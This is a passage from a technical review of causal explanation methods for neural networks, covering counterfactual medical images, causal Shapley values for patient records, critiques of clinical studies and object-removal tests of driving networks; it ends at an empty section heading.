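An explanation based on the generator before its additional training could have been badly wrong. At that stage, changing a patient's race changed the X-ray so little that the reader did only slightly better than guessing. If a diagnostic classifier's score had stayed the same, an auditor might have concluded that race did not affect the classifier, when the generator had barely changed the image.

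The results after training also need some caution, because the networks that measured the improvement had also guided the training. Adjusting an image generator until a network gives the desired reading is very close to classifier-driven editing. It can reward the generator for adding any marks the network responds to, even if they are unrelated to fluid, age or race.

Neither Pawlowski and colleagues nor De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used their generated scans to explain a diagnostic classifier. Both papers name explainability as a possible application, and the later one leaves demonstrating its benefit to future work. Applying the method to a classifier would be technically easy, since it only requires running the classifier on each original scan and its counterfactual. But the papers' results support claims about the generators, not about whether these pairs would reveal the shortcuts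 of a classifier used in a real hospital.

Diffusion models can also generate the scans. They learn to remove noise from an image in small steps, and can then produce a detailed image from pure noise. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues report that Sanchez and Tsaftaris had already used them for detailed counterfactuals, but only with causal models of two variables, whereas age → brain volume → scan has three. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) applies the approach to regressors, networks that output a quantity instead of a category. A better image helps a doctor see what has changed but, as the digit experiment showed, is little evidence that the change is correct.

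### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

Researchers cannot scan the same person at ages 60 and 80 on the same day, so they need a way to test counterfactual images without knowing the correct answer. In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) derived three tests from properties proven to hold for counterfactuals in every causal model under Pearl's theory. C(x, a, a′) denotes the image a generator returns when it changes the attributes of scan x from a to a′.

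- **Composition.** Changing nothing should return the original: C(x, a, a) = x. The test measures how far the returned image is from x, after one such request or after several in a row.
- **Effectiveness.** The requested change should be present. A program or network that reads attributes from images should find a′ in C(x, a, a′).
- **Reversibility.** Changing an attribute and changing it back should return the original: C(C(x, a, a′), a′, a) = x. This holds only if each image corresponds to a single setting of the noise, and for real scans it is usually hard to know whether that is so.

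Monteiro and colleagues applied the tests to coloured handwritten digits, and two deliberately useless generators showed why one test is not enough. The first always returned the original image. It scored perfectly on composition and reversibility, but when a different digit was requested, it produced that digit only 10.5 per cent of the time, about as often as chance would allow. The second drew a new image from the requested attributes without using the original. It produced the right digit 97 per cent of the time, but its composition error was 19.0, compared with 6.0 for the same network with its encoder in use. Even with the encoder, the error reached 17.4 after ten requests to change nothing, so the final image had little to do with the original.

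The same conflict occurs with better generators, but it is milder. Monteiro and colleagues used a hierarchical VAE to add or remove a smile in photographs of faces. When the model kept all 42 of its latent variables from the original photograph, the composition error was 3.7 and effectiveness was 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it kept only eight, the person in the picture was more likely to have the requested expression (effectiveness rose to 0.93) but less likely to be recognisably the same person (composition error rose to 20.9).

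Because of these trade-offs, *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) calls the tests inconclusive unless one model performs best on all three. It also notes that composition, as normally measured, involves no intervention. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter version that includes interventions. Changing a patient's age and then their sex should produce the same scan as changing both together, and the order of the changes should not matter.

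All these tests start from the new attributes a′ and do not check the part of the graph that produced them. The digit model that made strokes thicker but not brighter could pass all three, because it correctly drew the thickness and brightness it was given, even though that brightness was wrong. In the brain example, a generator could draw a perfect scan with a volume of 1,100 ml when the correct volume at age 80 would have been 1,150 ml.

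The tests score the generator and do not involve the diagnostic classifier. A generator with good scores is a better tool for examining a classifier, but the scores cannot show whether a particular explanation of the classifier is correct.

### Whether the edit reflects the classifier or the generator

The main objection to generated counterfactuals is that they may reveal the quirks of the generator. This objection applies to the claim that the score fell *because* the fluid had gone, not to the score itself. The classifier gives the edited scan that score however the scan was produced, and anyone with the file can check it.

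One source of error is the redrawing. A generator may smooth the texture of the lung even when the request is to change nothing, and the classifier may react to the smoothing. Let x̂ be the scan that comes back from a request to change nothing. The change in score then splits into two parts:

f(x̃) − f(x) = [f(x̃) − f(x̂)] + [f(x̂) − f(x)]

If a classifier scores the original scan 0.9, the unedited redrawing (x̂) 0.7 and the edited redrawing 0.1, then 0.2 of the apparent 0.8 effect comes from the redrawing and only 0.6 from the edit. Comparing the edited scan with x̂ instead of the original removes this error, at least if smoothing affects both equally. Pawlowski and colleagues' formula avoids the error altogether, because when the attributes stay the same, the two redrawings cancel and the formula returns the original scan.

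Entanglement is harder to deal with. If two features nearly always occur together in the training data, the generator may be unable to change one without changing the other. Monteiro and colleagues created this problem by giving each digit its own narrow range of colours, then tested whether their models could change the digit without changing the colour. One VAE's average colour error was 1.3 per cent when colour and digit were unrelated in training, and 10.7 per cent when they were correlated.

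The researchers tried to correct the problem by resampling the training data so that colour and digit appeared independently, which imitates an intervention. This only reduced the error to 6.4 per cent when every digit followed the colour rule, but reduced it to 2.3 per cent when 1 per cent of the digits could take any colour. These few exceptions accounted for most of the improvement because resampling can make rare combinations more common but cannot create missing ones.

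This suggests that to test for the drain shortcut, a hospital would need records of collapsed lungs without drains and of re-expanded lungs with drains still in place. Both occur in ordinary practice, the first before treatment and the second after it has worked. A shortcut based on a scanner used only in intensive care would be harder to test for, since no healthy patient would have been scanned on it.

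The same bias can also affect the networks that check the edits. Monteiro and colleagues' digit reader was 90.7 per cent accurate when trained on data with the 1 per cent of exceptions, compared with 99.2 per cent when trained on unbiased data. Resampling raised its accuracy to 96.7 per cent. Scores from the weaker readers still put the generators in nearly the same order, so these readers are adequate for choosing a generator but not for confirming that an edit changed only one thing.

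A generator can also miss a shortcut that the classifier uses. A 64-by-64 image is too coarse to show the small lettering in the corner of an X-ray, so a generator working at that size would never show that a classifier depends on it. The absence of a shortcut from a set of counterfactual images is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has none. Covering the lettering on the original scan and running the classifier again would be a better test, and needs no generator. Methods that look for the smallest set of pixels sufficient for a decision extend this idea. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) examines what counterfactual images are from the classifier's perspective.

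Real scans can sometimes substitute for the true counterfactual images, which are missing. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest using a second MRI of the same person, taken a few years later, as an approximate counterfactual for age. A hospital could similarly check a classifier without an image generator by comparing its scores on X-rays taken before and after a chest drain is inserted. The lung should look better in the second X-ray, so a sound classifier's score should fall. If the score rises instead, the drain is a likely cause.

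## Patient-record models explained by feature attribution that follows a causal graph

A patient's record lists named quantities such as age, temperature and creatinine level, so researchers can change one without an image generator. But these quantities affect one another. Anyone who asks what a network would have output if the patient had no fever must decide whether to change the pulse and white-cell count too.

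This problem arises whenever feature attribution leaves a feature out of the calculation. Researchers have proposed several ways to handle it, which can give completely different scores for the same patient and network.

### Sharing out a prediction

The Shapley value of feature i, the score that SHAP reports, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S of features that does not contain i, including the empty group. The term v(S) is the network's average output when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in that average when i also becomes known. The first bracket is the share of all n! orderings in which the features in S come first, i comes next and the rest follow. The Shapley value is therefore the average change from revealing i when the features are revealed one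 at a time in random order.

The scores always add up to the difference between this patient's output and the average output. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Shapley Values* that this holds for any choice of v, because the steps along each ordering start at the average output and end at this patient's. A correct sum is therefore not evidence that v was well chosen. v has to be chosen because a network cannot run with the temperature left blank, so something must be filled in.

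In an invented example, X₁ is the severity of an infection and X₂ is a fever, both on scales where the average patient has 0. The infection causes the fever, and the fever equals the infection on average. A network receives both numbers but simply outputs the fever. A patient arrives with X₁ = X₂ = 1, so the output is 1 and there is a difference of 1 to share out. With two features, the formula for the infection reduces to

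φ₁ = ½ · [v(X₁) − v(nothing)] + ½ · [v(X₁, X₂) − v(X₂)]

Three of these four values are beyond dispute. The average output is 0 when nothing is known, and the output is 1 whenever the fever is known. The dispute is over v(X₁), the average output when only the infection is known.

| Form | What fills in the fever | Infection's score | Fever's score | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The average over all patients, 0 | 0 | 1 | Which inputs does the network's calculation use? |
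| Causal | The average after do(X₁ = 1), which is 1 | ½ | ½ | How far does setting each feature in the patient move the output, counting its effects on other features? |
| Asymmetric | As for causal, but the infection always comes first | 1 | 0 | What does each feature add once its causes are known? |

All three concern the network's output, not the patient's recovery. Setting the infection to 1 raises the average output by 1 if the fever can change in response, and by 0 if someone has already fixed the fever's value. The causal score of ½ is the average of these two numbers and is not itself the size of any effect.

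### Choosing between the forms

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal form. They argue that absent features should keep their ordinary distribution, because changing the infection score entered into the network does not change the fever entered with it. They note that the theory behind SHAP called for conditional averages, which fill in the fever from patients with the same infection score, and that the software used marginal averages only as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to approximate the conditional averages more closely, which in the view of Janzing and colleagues made the method worse.

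Conditional averages give (½, ½) in the example, the same as causal ones. The two differ when the output depends on the cause rather than the effect, as in a second network that receives both numbers but outputs only the infection score. Conditional values give the fever half the credit, since feverish patients tend to have infections, but causal values give it none, because raising a patient's temperature would not cause an infection.

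Heskes and colleagues object to the marginal form because it ignores root causes, such as genetic markers, that act through other features. Their main demonstration used a model built from decision trees to predict bicycle rentals in Washington, so it is evidence about the scores and not about deep networks or patients. They compared a day in October 2012 with one in December, both at about 13°C and with a little over 6,000 predicted rentals. Marginal values explained the two predictions almost identically, attributing them to temperature. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season. Causal values gave weight to both temperature and season, which reflected the fact that 13°C is cool for early October and warm for December.

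A clinician trying to understand why a patient is at risk may well prefer the causal score, but that score could badly mislead an auditor checking whether the network uses its ethnicity input. Ethnicity can have a causal score far from zero even if the network ignores that input completely, because ethnicity may be linked to other features that the network does use. The marginal score would correctly be zero, but the network's outputs could still differ between ethnic groups.

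*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) introduced the asymmetric form, arguing that treating all orderings alike can hide known causal relationships. The user instead gives more weight to some orderings, such as those that place causes before effects. Heskes and colleagues found that the resulting scores can change when the causal graph gains an arrow that has no effect. In medical terms, their example could be a network that outputs 1 for patients who take exactly one of two drugs meant to be taken together. If half the patients take each drug, independently, both drugs score ¼ whenever the output is 1. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first drug to the second leaves the data unchanged, but the asymmetric scores become 0 and ½, while the causal scores remain at ¼ each.

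Few hospitals could draw a complete causal graph of a patient's record. The method of Heskes and colleagues requires only that the user order groups of features, such as age and sex first, then habits, then laboratory results, and state whether the features in each group influence one another or just share a hidden cause. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, computes both causal and asymmetric Shapley values from this kind of input.

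That second statement can determine the result. Heskes and colleagues consider two explanations for why obesity and sleep apnoea occur together: each worsens the other, or a genetic predisposition causes both. In a network that uses only the apnoea, obesity receives some of the attribution under the first explanation but none under the second. The records could look the same in either case, so the score depends on which explanation the user believes.

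Shapley values are also hard to compute. With 39 features, one exact value requires a sum over about 275 billion groups of features, so software has to use approximations. Causal values take more computation than marginal ones because the absent features must be drawn afresh to match the known ones. To draw them, Heskes and colleagues assumed that all features together follow a bell-shaped distribution, which poorly describes yes-or-no entries such as a diagnosis.

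### Setting one input at a time

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, avoid sharing out credit altogether. They treat the network as an SCM whose inputs cause its output, set one input by hand and average the output over the others. The average causal effect of setting input xᵢ to the value α is

ACE = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

The baseline is the average of the first term over the whole range of xᵢ, with every value treated as equally likely unless the user has better information about the distribution. A positive result means that setting xᵢ to α raises the output above its average for random values of xᵢ. Plotting the effect against α gives a curve for each input, such as risk against pulse rate.

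The obvious way to calculate the first term is to replace xᵢ by α in every patient's record, run the network on all of them and take the mean. Because that is slow with many inputs and values, Chattopadhyay and colleagues use an approximation:

E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ · Tr(H · C)

Here μ is the average patient with xᵢ set to α, H is the matrix of the network's second derivatives at μ, and C is the covariance matrix of the inputs under the intervention. "Tr" adds up the diagonal entries of the product. The first term is the network's output for the average patient, and the second corrects for the curvature of the network's response. The first-derivative term is zero because the patients' deviations from the average cancel out.

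The method assumes that no input causes another. In the infection example, it gives the infection an effect of 0 and the fever an effect of 1, as marginal Shapley values do. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) defines total, direct and indirect effects for inputs that do cause one another. Under those definitions, the infection and the fever each have a total effect of 1, which is entirely indirect for the infection and entirely direct for the fever. The total effects sum to 2, although the output is only 1, because either preventing the infection or bringing down the fever would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

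Chattopadhyay and colleagues criticise an older attribution method, Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's slopes along a path from a reference input to the patient's. Their example is the function y = a·b with the reference a = b = 2. When a is 3, Integrated Gradients attributes about 3.5 to a if b is 5, and about 51 if b is 100. They call this misleading because a has the same value both times. But raising a from 2 to 3 does add 5 to the output in the first case and 100 in the second. Averaging over b removes this difference. The average fairly describes the network's general behaviour, but it is a poor explanation of the output for a patient whose b is 100.

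### Three clinical pairings

Three clinical studies explain their results through interventions on inputs, or claim to, but none uses causal or asymmetric Shapley values. *Robust and interpretable unit level causal inference in neural networks* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examines a network that identifies short-sighted schoolchildren. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents cDEEP, which warns of six outcomes in intensive care, including sepsis and death. *DeepCausality* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) searches text for causes of a rare, unpredictable kind of liver injury from medicines.

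| Study | Data | Network | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 2,748 children in Anyang, China, followed for six years; 16 variables | Small feedforward network with two hidden layers | Accuracy 0.935, AUC 0.976 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 187,427 patients in two databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU; 39 variables | Attention network for readings over time, feedforward network for age, sex and ethnicity | AUC 0.915 for acute kidney injury, 0.688 for acute respiratory distress syndrome |
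| Wang and colleagues | 14,361 sentences from LiverTox, a reference database on medicines and the liver | BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical papers | Accuracy 0.92 |

Jin and colleagues trained their network, then looked for a causal graph among its 16 inputs. They used the PC algorithm, which starts by linking every pair of variables, deletes a link if the two variables are independent once others are held fixed, and then works out the directions of the remaining links. The resulting graph had 15 arrows among 10 variables. Most of the arrows led to axial length (the length of the eyeball) or refraction (the eye's focusing error).

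They then measured each input's effect on the network in one of three ways, depending on its place in the graph. For the six inputs without arrows, such as pulse rate and time outdoors, they used the approximation from 2019. That approximation assumes a smooth network, but the units in theirs have a sharp corner in their response, which the formula leaves out. For eight inputs that affect others, such as height, they estimated each link by linear regression, multiplied the coefficients along each path and passed the shifted averages to the network. For axial length and refraction, which have causes among the other inputs, they adjusted for those causes with propensity scores.

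Greater height raised the network's score for short-sightedness through a longer eye, which changed the refraction. The network responded in the direction found by earlier research for seven of the eight inputs that affect other inputs, and for pulse rate and time outdoors. It wrongly gave lower scores to children who drank more fizzy drinks, and the researchers also count its responses to near work and eggs as errors. They suspect that these habits were unevenly spread across groups of children. This is a useful result about the network, because its accuracy did not reveal the fault.

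cDEEP builds its graph during training. Every input at every point in time has a probability of being a direct cause of each outcome. Training alternates between improving the network's predictions with the current graph and adjusting the probabilities, with a penalty on their sum. An input keeps a high probability only if losing it would cost more in accuracy than it saves in penalty. Between 17 and 27 of the 39 variables survived for each outcome. A second graph links the variables to one another and yields chains such as chloride → blood urea nitrogen → circulatory failure. For an individual patient, a web tool shows how much the predicted risk moves when one reading changes and the rest stay fixed.

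Wang and colleagues labelled a sentence positive if it came from the entry for a medicine that experts rate as a well-known, known or highly likely cause of liver injury. They trained BioBERT to predict the label, and used another program to pick out 87 medical terms that occur more than 50 times. For each term, they compared the average scores of sentences with and without it. Sentences containing the term scored significantly higher for 24 of the terms. They set aside four drug names, and 18 of the remaining 20 terms agreed with a clinical guideline on liver injury.

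### Causes, signs and definitions

*DeepCausality* writes its comparison as DO(term) against NOT DO(term), but the comparison is observational because no sentence is changed. Sentences that mention fever had an average score of 0.383, against 0.241 for the others, and the two groups may differ in every other word too. Deleting "fever" from each sentence and running BioBERT again would be an intervention, and would show whether the word was a model-level cause of the score.

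Tuberculosis is one of the 18 terms, and two of the drug names that the researchers set aside, isoniazid and rifampin, are treatments for it. Sentences about the disease may score highly only because they come from the entries for those drugs. Ferreira-da-Silva, Cruz-Correia and Ribeiro (2025), in *Beyond black boxes*, a commentary on drug safety, describe the same error in patient data, where a model may attribute to one drug the harm caused by another that patients often take with it. They nevertheless welcome InferBERT, an earlier system by Wang's group, as a proof of concept for causal reasoning by AI, citing its accuracy of roughly 78 to 95 per cent in classifying reports of drug harm. But InferBERT could reach that accuracy even if every "cause" it identified were only a correlate.

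The guideline matches 18 of the 20 terms, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The matching terms include jaundice, cirrhosis and acute liver failure, which are signs or results of liver injury, and Wang and colleagues classify five of the 18 as clinical outcomes. The guideline lists age, pregnancy, alcohol and daily dose among its causal factors, but none of these is among the 18. The finding therefore shows which words are common in descriptions of medicines that harm the liver, and isn't about patients or, strictly, the model.

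cDEEP has a similar difficulty with signs. Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury partly from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that failing kidneys leave in the blood, and cDEEP lists creatinine as a direct cause of the injury. Clearing creatinine from the blood would not repair a kidney. Cheng and colleagues call it a diagnostic marker in their own discussion, and they describe the fast heartbeat in respiratory distress syndrome as a response to low oxygen.

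The confusion comes from cDEEP's definition of cause, a version of Granger causality in which an input causes an outcome if changing the input changes the network's prediction. By that definition, windscreen wipers would cause skids if a network used them to predict skids, even though rain causes both. Cheng and colleagues assume that an outcome cannot cause earlier readings, but a failing kidney raises creatinine before anyone makes the diagnosis.

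The numbers in cDEEP's web tool accurately describe the network's behavior, since they come from changing a reading and running the network again. But Cheng and colleagues also suggest that clinicians follow the chains backwards to find something they can treat, which assumes the chains also hold for patients. The 39 variables include no drugs, so a drug that changed both the chloride level and the circulation would be an unmeasured confounder. They do include the ventilator's pressure setting, but doctors tend to raise it for patients whose lungs are already doing badly. The researchers plan a version that takes treatments into account.

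The study of short-sightedness is circular because refraction, one of the 16 inputs, also defines the label. A child counts as short-sighted if refraction reached −0.5 dioptres or lower at any time in the six years. Several other inputs are totals or averages over the same period. The network therefore does more to recognise short-sightedness that has already developed than to forecast it, and refraction affects its score almost by definition. Logistic regression, a far simpler method, also reached an accuracy of 0.935, so these data did not need a deep network, although the researchers chose one partly because it is a typical black box.

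Jin and colleagues say their method is mainly meant to show the model's internal logic, and most of their findings concern the model. The arrows from height to axial length to refraction, however, are claims about children. These claims assume that the survey missed no common cause, and the path calculations also assume linear effects. Five refutation tests, including one that replaced a supposed cause with random values, gave error rates below 10 per cent. Such tests can show that an estimate is stable, but a stable estimate can still have cause and effect reversed.

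The researchers call time outdoors a causal precursor of short-sightedness that could guide lifestyle advice, but in their graph it has no arrow to axial length, refraction or anything else. Their measurements show that the network's score falls when the figure for outdoor time rises. The randomised trials of outdoor time that they cite are a much better basis for advice to parents.

### New patients and new hospitals

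Causal inputs are supposed to help a network stay accurate in new settings. Cheng and colleagues support this with a theorem that a predictor using only the outcome's direct causes has the smallest possible worst-case error if the graph is correct and new settings differ only through interventions that leave the outcome's mechanism unchanged.

They tested the idea by training on patients aged 75 or under and testing on the 51,617 patients aged 76 or over. They also trained on admissions before 2014 and tested on later ones. In most comparisons, cDEEP with only its selected variables equalled or beat other methods of handling such shifts. But a version that received all 39 variables did better still.

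That result is consistent with the theorem, which is about the worst possible shift, because growing older is a mild one. Creatinine is a useful sign of kidney trouble at both 60 and 80, whether or not it is a cause. But the result gives no reason to think that dropping the "non-causal" variables made predictions more accurate. Dropping them did reduce the number of separate values fed to the network by 80 per cent.

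Cheng and colleagues pooled the two databases, and neither test involved a new hospital. They could have trained on one database and tested on the other, or held back some of the many American centres in eICU. It is unknown whether cDEEP would keep its accuracy in a hospital it had never received data from.

In the study of Anyang children, the causal analysis came after training and did not change the network, so it could not have affected accuracy in Anyang or elsewhere. The paper reports no test in another city.

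*DeepCausality* could not be tested on new hospitals, but testing it on medicines absent from its training data would be a fair equivalent. Wang and colleagues divided their sentences between training and testing without keeping each medicine's entry together. Every sentence in an entry has the same label, so BioBERT could do well by recognising a medicine it had met in training. A model that always answered "negative" would have been right for 75 per cent of the test sentences. Ferreira-da-Silva and colleagues call for shared test sets of medicines known to cause a reaction and medicines known not to, and report that very few such sets exist.

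## Driving networks explained by changing the scene

A street scene consists of separate things, much as a patient's record consists of separate readings. Researchers can take a pedestrian out of the picture, or turn a green light red, and see whether a driving network's output changes. They have done this with three kinds of network:

- steering networks, which compute a steering angle from camera images;
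- path predictors, which take the recent movements of nearby road users and forecast where one of them will go next;
- planners, which output the car's own path and speed for the next few seconds.

Some planners are end-to-end, meaning one network turns sensor data into driving decisions. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) contrasts this with the older modular design, in which separate programs detect objects, locate the car, plan and steer. Engineers can trace a fault in a modular system to one program, but errors pass from each program to the next and build up. An end-to-end network avoids this build-up but has no separate parts to inspect. Many driving networks are trained by imitation, which adjusts them until their outputs match what an expert driver did in the same situations.

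In each of the explanation methods, researchers run the network on a scene, then remove, mask or alter one element and run the network again with everything else unchanged. The difference between the two outputs is that element's effect on the network, and if the difference is clear, the element is a model-level cause. The element may not be what made a human driver brake in the same scene, although some studies use the network to find out what did.

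### Checking what attention maps highlight

Some networks contain an attention mechanism, which gives each region or object a weight and passes on more information from those with larger weights. Developers often display these weights as an explanation. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) tested in four steps whether the highlighted regions affected a steering network. They used about 16 hours of driving video from California, and their network gave a weight to each of 200 cells in the image.

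1. Scatter 500 points over the images, with more points where attention is high.
2. Group neighbouring points into clusters and draw an outline round each cluster.
3. Set all the pixels inside one outline to zero and run the network again.
4. Keep that cluster on the map only if the steering predictions get worse.

On one set of recordings, 62 per cent of the clusters were spurious, and on another, 58 per cent were. Attention did not make the steering less accurate. On the first set, the network's average error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, depending on a training setting, compared with 2.54 and 2.58 degrees for two networks without attention.

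The test measures accuracy, so it can miss a region's influence on the output. Suppose the human driver steered straight ahead and the network steered 2 degrees to the left. If masking a road sign moves the network's answer to 2 degrees to the right, the error is still 2 degrees, so the test removes the sign from the attention map even though masking it moved the output by 4 degrees. The test also starts from the attention map, so it cannot find anything the map leaves out.

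Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, looked for both kinds of mistake in a current planner, PlanT 2.0, which learned from 500,000 scenes driven by a rule-based program. It receives the surrounding objects as a list of boxes, so the researchers could delete one without leaving a hole in a picture. They removed each object in turn from more than 80,000 simulated scenes and calculated its relevance:

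R = max(change in planned speed / 2.0 m/s, average shift in planned path / 1.5 m)

An object counts as relevant if R is above 1. For example, if removing a van raises the planned speed from 5 to 8 m/s and shifts the path by 0.3 m, R is 1.5 (the larger of 1.5 and 0.2), so the van is relevant.

They then ranked the objects by attention and flagged those above the first sharp drop in the ranking. They tried three ways of adding up attention across the network, and the table gives results for the one that found the most relevant objects. The "found" columns use the definition of a sharp drop that found the most, and the last column uses the definition that gave the fewest false alarms, so no single setting achieved both.

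| Road | Found, when one object was relevant | Found, when two were relevant | Correct, when attention flagged one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, single lane | 98.3% | No such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Junction, single lane | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Junction, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

Attention did well at finding the relevant object on a simple road because it tends to fall on the vehicle directly ahead. But removing that vehicle often made no difference, which is why nearly three-quarters of the flags there were false alarms. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suspect this tendency comes from the rule-based program, which sets its speed by the vehicle ahead. At one junction, attention picked out a vehicle that was leaving and missed another crossing the planner's path.

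The thresholds of 2.0 m/s and 1.5 m are based on how much the planner's output changes when the same objects are listed in a different order. Of those changes, 99 per cent fall below the thresholds. Removing an object therefore counts as having no effect even if it alters the planned speed by 1.5 m/s (5.4 km/h), so some of the false alarms may be objects with real but smaller effects. Even so, developers who can delete an object and check whether the plan changes have little reason to rely on attention weights to find out what influenced the planner.

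### Braking because the brake light is on

Changing the scene can also reveal that a network has learned the wrong reason for a correct action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so the light predicts the driver's next action very well, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. It matches the recordings closely but drives badly, because the light never comes on when nobody else is there to press the brake. An identical network trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on what is on the road, such as a pedestrian ahead, and drives well.

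This is causal confusion, because the network brakes in response to a light that the human driver's braking turned on. Switching the light on in a picture of an empty road would expose the fault. More recordings of the same kind would not, since the light predicts braking in those too.

The dashboard story is an illustration. De Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on two standard control tasks and three Atari games, adding the player's previous action to the network's input. In the games, this action appeared as a number on the screen. With the extra information, the networks needed many more demonstrations to play well, or never did. In Pong, adding the number made the network fit unseen demonstrations better but score lower when it played.

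As evidence from driving, they reproduce results that Dequan Wang and colleagues obtained in a video game. A network that also received the car's past positions fitted the recordings better than one that did not. However, it covered only about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

To correct the confusion, de Haan and colleagues describe the scene as a list of factors and train one network to act on any subset of them. The network then plays with different subsets, and a linear regression estimates how much each factor adds to the score. This avoids trying every combination, which for the 30 factors used in Pong would mean about a billion. In the two control tasks, a few dozen trial runs were enough to find the correct factors. In Pong, the method kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the number. The method produces a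 readable list of the factors the repaired network uses, but it does not explain the original network.

Trial runs are harder to arrange with a real car. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) also points out that the tests used simplified settings in which the researchers had planted the misleading signal. It addresses one common form of the problem, in which the network copies its previous action, without requiring any driving during training. More recently, *GABRIL* (2025) steered training towards what matters by using records of where people looked, and also improved OREO, an older remedy that hides random objects during training. Remedies like these aim to improve behaviour, and someone would still have to change the scene to find out what the resulting network responds to.

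### What made the driver stop

Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, used a network to explain a human driver's behaviour. The network takes about a second of video from the driver's car and predicts "Go" or "Stop", where "Stop" includes yielding and swerving. When it predicts "Stop", the method removes each vehicle and pedestrian in turn, and takes the one whose removal gives the highest "Go" score to be what made the driver stop.

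Training required labels only for what the driver did, not for the objects. Li, Chan and Chen tested the method on a Honda dataset of 104 hours of ordinary driving, part of which is annotated with the object responsible for the driver's action. A choice counted as correct if its box overlapped the annotated box by at least a set threshold, and the table gives the average accuracy over ten thresholds, in per cent.

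| How the object was chosen | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Where a model expects a driver to look | 16.8 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 21.3 |
| Highest attention weight | 36.5 | 21.2 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Kim and Canny's masking test, adapted to objects | 41.9 | 21.5 | 34.6 | 62.7 |
| Removal by Li, Chan and Chen | 43.0 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 81.0 |

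Both methods that rerun the network beat the one that reads its attention, by a wide margin for parked vehicles and congestion. The newer removal method beats the masking test by only about one point for crossing vehicles, and its lead for pedestrians is based on 84 frames. The removal method still picks the wrong object more than half the time, except in congestion, where the correct object is usually the car in front.

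The removal test can correctly explain the network's output even when it picks out the wrong object as the cause of the driver's behavior. In one failure, the driver was waiting to turn right and had stopped for a car, but the test picked out a white pickup truck because the network had misjudged where the driver was going. The truck may well have been what kept the network's "Stop" score high. Scores against human annotations therefore depend on both how well the network imitates drivers and how well the removal test explains the network. *DROID* (2021), an extended version of the study, redesigned the driver model and also tested how well it predicted drivers' responses and intentions.

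The same comparison with people has since exposed a weakness in vision-language models, which take images and text as input and can write out reasons for their driving decisions. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that masking irrelevant objects changed the models' decisions about as much as masking relevant ones, while people changed their decisions only when relevant objects were masked.

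### One object at a time, or all the bystanders

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar test to path predictors. Five people watched each 20-second scene from a Waymo collection and marked every road user that influenced the self-driving car. A road user counted as causal if at least one person marked it, and on average only 13 per cent did. The researchers then deleted the non-causal road users and had three types of predictor forecast the car's path again. Since the deleted road users had not influenced the car, the forecasts should have stayed the same.

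The deletions changed the predictors' error by an average of 25 to 38 per cent, counting both rises and falls. Each predictor offers six possible paths, and its error is the average distance between the true path and the closest of the six. For MultiPath++, the average change was 0.141 m, or 37.5 per cent of the original error, but the average error rose by only 5 per cent, from 0.376 to 0.395 m. Its forecast improved in 43 per cent of scenes. The predictors were unstable more than they were consistently worse. In most scenes the error changed by 0.1 m or less, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, which raised the average change.

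Some predictors may have inferred the road layout from the other cars, even though they received a detailed map as input. After the deletions, Roelofs and colleagues found forecasts that broke the rules of the road layout. A row of parked cars is a fair sign of where the road runs, and it seems to have influenced these networks' forecasts even though it does not influence where the self-driving car goes.

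*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) objects that the annotators judged road users one by one, whereas the test removes them in groups. Removing two people together may matter even if removing either one alone would not, and the forecast would then be right to change. The annotators were told to mark anyone they were unsure about, which makes this less likely.

Removing objects one at a time has the opposite problem, as Roelofs and colleagues note. If two pedestrians are blocking the road, removing either one still leaves a reason to stop, so the test identifies neither as a cause. Li, Chan and Chen found the same problem with traffic lights. When a driver is waiting behind another car at a red light, the annotators name the car as the cause, but the driver would still wait without it.

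This also slightly weakens the case against attention. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez removed one object at a time, so they could have classed both pedestrians as irrelevant and counted attention to either as a false alarm. Removing pairs as well would fix this for two pedestrians but not for a crowd, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra object. Finding the smallest combination behind a decision or a crash is a separate search problem.

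### Switching off a planner's inputs

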